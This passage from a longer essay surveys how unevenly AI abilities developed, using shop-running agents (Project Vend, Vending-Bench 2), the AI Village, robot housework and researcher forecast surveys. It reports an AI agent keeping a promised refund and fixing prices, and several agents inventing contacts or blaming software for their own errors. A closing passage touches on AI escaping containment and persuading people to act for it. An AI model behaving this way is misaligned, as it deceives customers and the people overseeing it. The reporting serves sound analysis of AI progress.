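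### Running shops and holding events

The best-known failures come from much easier work. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and chatted with customers, while Andon's staff did the physical work.

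Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper, Claudius, that was good at finding unusual products but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

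None of these tasks needs rare talent. Most adults who could write such polished messages to suppliers would also know not to sell at a loss week after week. The model's uneven performance is the kind that the early writers predicted.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 took over the shop. It opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic had also given the agent better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, so the improvement came from some mixture of better models and these changes. Aschenbrenner's idea of a "hobbled" model fits part of the improvement, since a human shopkeeper with no record of costs would lose money too.

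The newer models were still gullible, as the older one had been. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic put a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock and buying a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

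The reporters were trying to make it fail, and Toner lists adversaries among the causes of uneven performance. A human shopkeeper would rarely meet dozens of customers who spend their working day trying to trick them. But a human would become suspicious after the first few tricks, and a model that doesn't learn from one conversation to the next may fall for the same trick again.

A later model had different faults. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business in which a model starts with $500 and trades for a year. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, far more than earlier models. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to make money, and Andon Labs found that it had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and had fixed prices with competitors. The model was no longer too generous, but a shop owner still couldn't trust it to deal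 with customers unsupervised. The simulation also has no reporters or other real customers, so the profit doesn't show that the model would do as well in a real office.

In April 2025 the non-profit Sage started the AI Village, which gives several models a computer each and a shared chat, sets them a goal, and lets the public watch. The first four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a month. One of them, GPT-4o, contributed little because it kept pausing itself for no clear reason, and Sage replaced it. Another group of agents wrote an interactive story and found 23 people to attend a reading in a San Francisco park. While they were planning it, OpenAI's o3 mentioned a contact list of 93 people that it had made up, and the others spent a long time looking for it.

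When the agents ran competing online shops, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed faulty software for problems it had mostly caused by clicking in the wrong place. Models other than o3 also invented contacts. Later in 2025, newer Claude models tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and journalists, but most were never delivered because the models had made up the addresses.

Most of these models were at least a year old by December 2026, and newer models are much better at long tasks. The cases are good evidence that AI abilities were uneven in 2025, but weaker evidence about how the models that now prove theorems would run a shop. The best test would be to give the newest model the original shop, with the same tools and with customers who try just as hard to trick it.

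### Housework

Robots have improved more slowly. Bengio and colleagues included useful housework among the things AI still couldn't do in February 2026, and according to Stanford's index for that year, robots succeeded at household tasks 12% of the time. On a set of simulated tasks, such as picking up and placing objects, they succeeded 89.4% of the time. Simulated objects have known shapes and stay where the program put them, while a real kitchen has wet plates, soft packaging and drawers that stick.

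Some recent results are better. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes training its robots on chores that an outside engineer had proposed as a challenge, including washing a greasy pan, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key. The robots succeeded about half the time. A version of the same model that had not first learned from robots doing other tasks failed at every chore, which is evidence for the view that robots mainly lack data. But the robots had practised each chore beforehand, and they are still far behind a ten-year-old, who can do such chores in an unfamiliar kitchen.

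The robot's body is also part of the problem. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person wearing a headset controlled it from another room, and the robot took five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. The operator could see and understand the kitchen well, so poor judgement can't explain the delay, and even a very capable program would have been slow with the same hands and cameras.

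Self-driving cars remain the exception. They work because companies have spent many years on one physical task, roads have painted lines and traffic rules, and a car seldom has to touch anything.

### Work that a computer can check and work that it can't

A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, but not most of the work in a shop or a kitchen. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, and so exaggerate how close that automation is. In their CRUX project, they gave leading agents open-ended research tasks, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

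Most people couldn't write an acceptable research paper either, and journals and conferences reject many papers by professional scientists. The rejections of the agents' papers show that they fell short of experts, which is a much higher standard than the one Claudius failed to meet. These rejections also come from a single round of tests, which can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

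Even in mathematics, a computer can check only part of the work. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers let their AI agents work on open problems and Lean checks the proofs. Sometimes a person or program had mistranslated a problem into Lean, and the agent gave a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone who understands the original question therefore still has to check that the proof answers it.

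Judging whether a result is important is harder still. OpenAI's November paper on multiplying tables of numbers included, as a step in a long argument, a result about how many logic gates a computer needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates. Researchers had been trying to prove something of this kind since the early 1970s, but OpenAI did not present it as a discovery. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Zamir found the text long and hard to follow, and wasn't sure anyone at OpenAI had seen how important the step was.

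A human mathematician who had proved that result would have put it in the title. So a model may be much better than people at finding a proof but much worse at telling readers which part matters. Models can also write far more code than a proof needs. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Alpöge said many of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof were garbage, and that other people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. The checker accepts long proofs as well as short ones, so training a model on the checker's results does little to encourage shorter proofs.

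### Where the work piles up

In most sciences, researchers still have to test a correct argument by experiment. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of them used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing ideas and checking AI's output.

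Experiments can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten months, four for reading, analysis and writing, and six for experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 months, so the scientist finishes only about one and a half times as many projects. Making that part another ten times as fast would save less than two more weeks. The scientist would also have more time to think of new hypotheses, but the laboratory couldn't test them any faster.

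The seven-hour figure calls for caution, because the programmers in METR's study believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Answers to the question about backlogs are probably more reliable, since scientists can see how many experiments are waiting. But a growing backlog could also mean that scientists now write down weak ideas they would once have dropped.

Other surveys have found a similar pattern in where AI helps. In spring 2026, the Pistoia Alliance, a group of life-science organisations, asked 300 industry leaders where AI was delivering value. According to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% named regulatory documents and reports, 21% research analysis, 13% automated workflows and experiments, and 1% the laboratory bench. Laboratory robot makers are trying to make AI more useful at the bench, and some companies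 already let customers order experiments in plain English.

### Which cases people hear about

Stories about AI reach the public because they are impressive or funny. Agents that do ordinary jobs adequately get less attention, so the published cases make AI look more uneven than it is. One of the most repeated episodes from Project Vend is the day Claudius promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although the discounts did the shop more harm.

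Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI reported how many problems it had given the model, which is more than most announcements disclose, but not which ones the model failed to solve. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues use a striking claim by Google to argue for independent evaluation.

One success shows that AI can do a task, but one failure is weak evidence that it can't, because the same model might succeed on the next attempt or with a better tool. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the first AI results in research mathematics an "existence proof", since one important theorem is enough to establish that AI can prove important theorems. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity.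 Physicists haven't found one either, so the attempt doesn't show whether AI is worse than people at physics.

Repeated failures at tasks that most people can do are much better evidence of weakness. Models from two companies invented contact details over several months, and Claudius gave away money under three different versions of Claude. The evidence that AI systems have weak physical skills is stronger still, because it comes from success rates over many tasks.

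### The predicted order and the observed order

Drexler wrote in 1986 that automated engineering might come before a machine that could pass for human in conversation, but conversation came first. By 2023 GPT-4 could talk fluently about almost anything, but it usually failed at computer tasks that take a person more than a few minutes. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with another person picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. A model that could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours half the time arrived only in 2026, and those were computer tasks, not the design of physical machines that Drexler had in mind.

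He was right that a machine could be superb at technical work without being socially skilled, as the latest models' skill at mathematics and Claudius's poor shopkeeping suggest. He didn't foresee that engineers would train machines on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains much more conversation than detailed engineering designs.

J. Storrs Hall described reading and writing in 2007 as abilities that hadn't yet reached the human range. They have since become two of the main things people use AI for. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists, and reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, so they treated the model as a capable assistant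 that still needed supervision. These results make Hall's description out of date but don't make his forecast wrong, because he hadn't predicted which ability would enter the human range next. His term "diahuman" also fits better now that a single model can be above the human range in some abilities and below it in others.

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might beat people at programming before it had general human-level intelligence, and this has broadly happened. Understanding AI estimates that the 17 million lines of Lean in the Riemann proof exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written. Whether the AI beat people depends on the measure, though. No human could compete on speed and correctness, but the proof needed drastic cuts, and a good programmer would have written something shorter.

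Yudkowsky's explanation has less support than his prediction. He expected designers to build a special sense for code into the AI. Designers of language models instead trained them on code and on tasks with automatic tests, which is closer to Hall's comparison with an adult who learns to read. Yudkowsky also expected AI to manage at least simple conversation before it reached general human-level ability, and it did.

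Moravec came closest to predicting the order in which abilities would develop. He expected reasoning programs to become "quite superhuman" while robots were still learning to cope with kitchens, which fits the state of mathematics and housework in late 2026 very well. He expected this to take until about the early 2030s, so reasoning programs are slightly ahead of his schedule. Robots are well behind it, since he expected them to be rehearsing recipes in simulation and then cooking them by now.

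Moravec expected machines to reach a full understanding of language after perception and movement. He grouped language with the human abilities that depend on a body and on experience of the world. Models instead made substantial progress in language from text alone, and they could discuss a dish such as beef Stroganoff years before any robot could reliably make it.

### Whether mixed systems mattered

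Hall expected AI in this stage to have little effect on "the human condition". Some evidence from 2026 supports him. Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences, even if the review confirms that his own hypothesis is false. A saving of 1.6% on a list of a billion numbers is also too small to change people's lives.

Mathematicians have already seen large changes. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter warning that AI companies were using open problems to test their models and might close lines of inquiry without producing any understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians signed it. HAWK's designers gave up on a system that experts had examined for two years. The AI systems behind these effects still had serious gaps, so Hall was wrong if he meant that a system with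 mixed abilities couldn't transform a profession.

The phrase "human condition" sets a higher standard than that, and it is too early to say whether AI has met it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs quickly but trials in patients still take years. On this view, Hall could be right about the next few years but not the next few decades.

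He assumed in his forecast that the stage would be short, but by his own reckoning it has lasted nearly twenty years. For most of that time he was right about its effects, because the best programs were specialists such as chess engines. That changed when a single model could do mathematics, write code and read scientific papers.

Hall also said little about whether mixed systems could help to build their successors. In the reaction to the Riemann proof that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI. The reviewers who rejected the CRUX papers give a reason for doubt. An AI researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but choosing which method to try and recognising an unexpected result as important are open-ended tasks. If those tasks take up most of a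 researcher's time, Yudkowsky's argument covers only a small part of the work, though good judgement about which methods to try matters much less if computers can cheaply test thousands of them.

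## Whether forecasters knew which abilities would come first

Moravec was largely right that reasoning would come first, but with enough forecasters, someone is likely to get the order right by luck. A better test of whether the order was predictable is to ask hundreds of AI researchers when AI will be able to do each task on the same list, then compare their answers with what happens. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed researchers this way four times since 2016.

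### Four surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first round of the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and at least 24 respondents considered each one. Some gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 25 or 50 years.

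AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same. The table below takes its respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and its dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round. Each date is the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which would end the mixed stage.

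| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The forecast date moved 19 years closer over eight years. Twelve years of that shift happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT had made language models famous.

These are rough opinions, though. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents answered 2098. A machine that could do every task could do every occupation, so the two dates should be about the same. Portfolio adds that only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and that the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

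The dates for individual tasks are a better test of the order, because many of them have passed.

### The right number of successes, but the wrong tasks

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts and found their accuracy "mind-boggling". The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had been 90% sure of only one thing that didn't happen, which was that AI would by then have beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

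The same grades are less flattering about the order. The typical researcher in 2016 expected AI to reach 11 of the 32 milestones by 2023, and it reached exactly 11. But only five of those were among the 11 that the researchers had expected. Someone who drew 11 milestones out of a hat would have got about four right on average. (A second table in the review counts two of the successes, transcribing speech and turning a video into a 3D scene, as not yet achieved. That would leave nine successes, still with only five of the expected ones.)

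The six unexpected successes all involved language, programming or vision, while four of the six disappointments involved laundry or video games. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper described the same pattern in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023, writing that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming more quickly.

The table shows eight of the milestones, in the order that the 2016 respondents expected them.

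| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write an essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
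| Answer questions that have no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

AI reached the poker and essay milestones when the researchers expected. But they expected it to master Angry Birds and laundry before it could write an essay or a Python program, and it learned to write and program first. They put proving theorems last of all 32 milestones, 20 years after writing a bestselling novel, but AI did it 40 years earlier than they forecast. The theorem date comes from this year's results, and the other outcomes are as Alexander graded them.

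The novel is harder to place in the order because a bestseller depends on marketing and fame as well as writing, and a novelty could sell well without being good. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey expected an AI bestseller before 2030, so that date had become earlier too.

The order the researchers expected in 2016 looks a lot like the order of difficulty for people. Almost anyone can fold a shirt, writing an essay takes some schooling, and proving a publishable theorem usually takes a doctorate. The single-scale view would predict this order, but Moravec had explained in 1988 why that view was a bad guide to machines. The researchers' answers about jobs followed the same pattern. Depending on where they had studied, they typically expected AI to be able to replace retail sales staff within 10 to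 20 years, surgeons within 31 to 46, and AI researchers within 80 to 124.

Many of the answers were probably guesses. Alexander suggests that respondents gave a task about three years if it sounded easy, five to ten if it sounded moderately hard, and about fifty if it sounded very hard. His list fits this pattern, with 15 of its 32 milestones dated 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. These include writing Python, winning a 5-kilometre race and composing a song that could pass for one by Taylor Swift. Giving the same date for such different tasks doesn't really predict the order in which AI would master them.

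The dates weren't always consistent either. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to do every task better than people by 2061, but not to prove publishable theorems until 2066. This may be because different people answered the two questions, but it is another sign that few of them had thought much about mathematics.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2024

The 2022 respondents did worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came sooner than they had expected and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did.

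This comparison exaggerates the bias. The earliest date that the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023. But he also has stronger evidence. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, achieved five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Some milestones had been achieved before the survey. A program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents in 2022 predicted that this would happen in 2027.

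The forecasters also did badly at predicting the order in which AI would gain abilities. Alexander puts the correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones AI achieved at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship. They expected Angry Birds to be the first task AI achieved.

Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' forecast for when AI would produce publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, and their forecast for when it would match the best students in the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027. These two mathematics forecasts changed more than any others on the list. The date for a typical milestone moved three years later.

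Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was still decades away, at about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. They include the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, so the AI results of autumn 2026 came about 28 years before the median date.

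In that survey, researchers expected machines to be better than people at every task 12 years before a machine solved such a problem. The two forecasts are consistent, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail at problems that none of them can solve. But the gap suggests that researchers still expected the hardest mathematics to be the last thing AI would do.

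Forecasters also disagreed widely, which a median doesn't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. So some experts expected AI to be good at mathematics fairly soon, but anyone relying on expert opinion would have had to know which experts to believe.

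### Forecasts of FrontierMath

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade than forecasts of milestones. FrontierMath, for example, contains hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take an expert hours or days to solve, and a computer can check the answers.

At first sight, forecasters predicted the best FrontierMath score of 2025 almost perfectly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI, who expected faster progress than nearly anyone else. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

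But the forecasters had help from news that came out while people were still filling in the survey. OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the median forecast made before the announcement was below 24%, so AI had already passed that forecast for the end of 2025 before the year began.

In August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most others on his panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

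Todd gives two reasons for the mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one because he wasn't sure the faster one would last. He also assumed that scores would keep rising by the same number of points. On a difficult benchmark, a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of a two-point gain for the second model would be far too low.

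He also underestimated AI's progress in research, giving it only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new insight. That was a reasonable belief about the order of abilities, but the gap turned out to be small. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, became one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

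### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, made forecasts about a wider range of abilities. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She graded these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026) as of August 13.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) | Result by August |
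|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Easier task done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Party unclear, wedding clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Neither done, but the easier one close |
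| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Make a ten-hour text game as good as the best | Easier task probably done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Easier task done, harder one done "in spirit" |

Those odds implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August it had clearly done two of the easier tasks, probably a third, and arguably one of the harder ones, in mathematics. So her forecast total was about right or a little low. She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her predictions, both kinds of game work a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track.

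The grading needed some judgement. Several people told Cotra that AI could prove publishable theorems but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She had two AI models help her, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. One answer was that an AI had probably organised one without anybody reporting it, and the other was that none had.

The wedding task was easier to grade. Cotra says she would have heard if an AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, and she attributes the absence of one to agents' poor reliability and judgement. In August 2026, then, AI was still strong at proving theorems and weak at planning weddings, a contrast that Understanding AI later used. Cotra also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to suit AI.

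### Whether everything simply came sooner

The 2016 survey's forecasts were too late for theorems and too early for laundry. Forecasters expected AI to take 50 years to prove theorems, and it took 10. They expected it to take about five years to do laundry, and it still couldn't after seven. Underestimating the speed of AI can't explain both errors, so no single correction would fix all the dates and leave the order unchanged.

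Later forecasters erred more generally by underestimating progress in both broad knowledge and mathematics, though they were much further off in mathematics. In 2021, professional-level forecasters expected the best model to score 57% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and about 13% on the MATH competition problems by June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, the actual scores were 68% and 50%.

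AI's progress in programming has surprised people too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one recent set soon after the survey closed.

Some forecasts were too high. The 421 forecasters expected a score of 88% on one programming benchmark, slightly above the actual 80.9%. They also expected about three times as many Americans as actually did to name technology as the country's most important problem. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised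 that to about 75%. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on employment or the economy as a whole.

Since about 2021 most forecasters have underestimated language models, particularly their mathematics, while the 2016 researchers overestimated robots and game-playing programs. According to a Stanford report summarised in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), people had believed that creative work, mathematics and software development were all beyond AI's reach. But the 2016 researchers expected AI to write simple programs and hit songs by 2026. In these three fields, they thought only research mathematics and novels were several decades away.

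### How much credit a vague forecast earns

A vague forecast may look wise whatever happens, which makes it hard to compare with one that gives a date and can be proved wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) offer a way to compare them in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They count any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types: dated outcomes, scenarios of the form "if this happens, so will that", plans for achieving something, and general claims about the field.

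The early writers made four types of prediction. Moravec's timetable for robots gives dated outcomes, Yudkowsky's claim about programming is a scenario, and Drexler's 2015 proposal is a plan. Yudkowsky also made the general claim that AI would not have a humanlike balance of abilities.

Armstrong and colleagues find that working out what a prediction rules out usually makes it weaker than it first seemed, but also more likely to be true. Suppose any of ten abilities could come first and nobody knows which. A forecaster who names one has a 10% chance of being right by luck. One who says only that the ten won't all arrive together is almost certain to be right, so deserves very little credit. One who says that engineering *might* come first, as Drexler did in 1986, can hardly be wrong. The fact that conversation came first counts little against his forecast, but if engineering had come first,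 he would have deserved less credit than someone who had firmly predicted it.

By this standard, Moravec deserves the most credit for predicting the order in which abilities would arrive, because he named both the leading and the lagging ones and said the gap would last for decades. He is also the most to blame for wrong dates, because he said when his robots would arrive and a vaguer writer would not have.

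Armstrong and colleagues also suggest asking whether the prediction would still have come true if history had gone slightly differently. If people had not put so much writing online, language models might have come much later, and Drexler's engineering programs might have come first. The order therefore depended partly on an accident that nobody in 1986 could have known about. AI systems would still have been uneven after almost any such change, because no plausible source of training data covers every human ability equally well.

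It is also hard to know in advance which forecasters to trust. Armstrong and colleagues studied five famous predictions, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where leading scientists planned to make rapid progress on AI. The proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, but it was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many AI researchers disliked, was much closer to the truth.

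They also found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made surprisingly good predictions but graded them very inaccurately. That is a reason to be cautious about Cotra's and Todd's grades of their own forecasts. But both mostly reported that AI had progressed faster than they forecast, and anyone can check Todd's FrontierMath numbers.

### Partly general systems on sale

AI Impacts told survey respondents to judge whether machines could do a task and to ignore whether anyone would use them for it. Respondents therefore didn't have to consider what companies would do with a system that was good at only some of the listed tasks.

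Lukas Gloor, in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, argues that people who worried about AI did not foresee that general AI would be much easier to build than AI that was superhuman at everything. They debated at length whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. Because general AI came first, companies had useful products to sell long before superhuman AI, and they connected those products to the internet themselves. Gloor worries that a habit of releasing each new model will be hard to break once the models become dangerous.

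He compares the mistake to forecasting an epidemic without allowing for people's reactions. Such a forecast might show hospitals filling up while everyone keeps eating in restaurants. Similarly, a forecast in which AI steadily improves but no company tries to profit from it along the way makes little sense.

Gloor wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had described this future. Kaj Sotala, one of Armstrong's co-authors, replied that he had. In 2015 and 2018 he had discussed the financial incentives to deploy increasingly sophisticated narrow systems until one of them became general. Sotala accepted that he had missed one detail, the custom of releasing a single pre-trained model for all sorts of uses. Moravec had also expected robots with obvious weaknesses to become an enormous industry.

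Another reader explained why buyers put up with AI's weaknesses. AI art may be worse than the best human art, or even average human art, but it costs pennies, much as machine-made T-shirts are cheaper than tailored clothes. Sales figures support this: superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July, although Cotra judged a month later that AI was nowhere near being able to plan a wedding.

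The order in which abilities arrive also affects how dangerous these systems are. One reader of Gloor's post expected people to be able to unplug the first AIs slightly smarter than humans, because capable robots would still be years away and the AIs would need people to keep their computers running. Another replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could persuade people to do the physical work.
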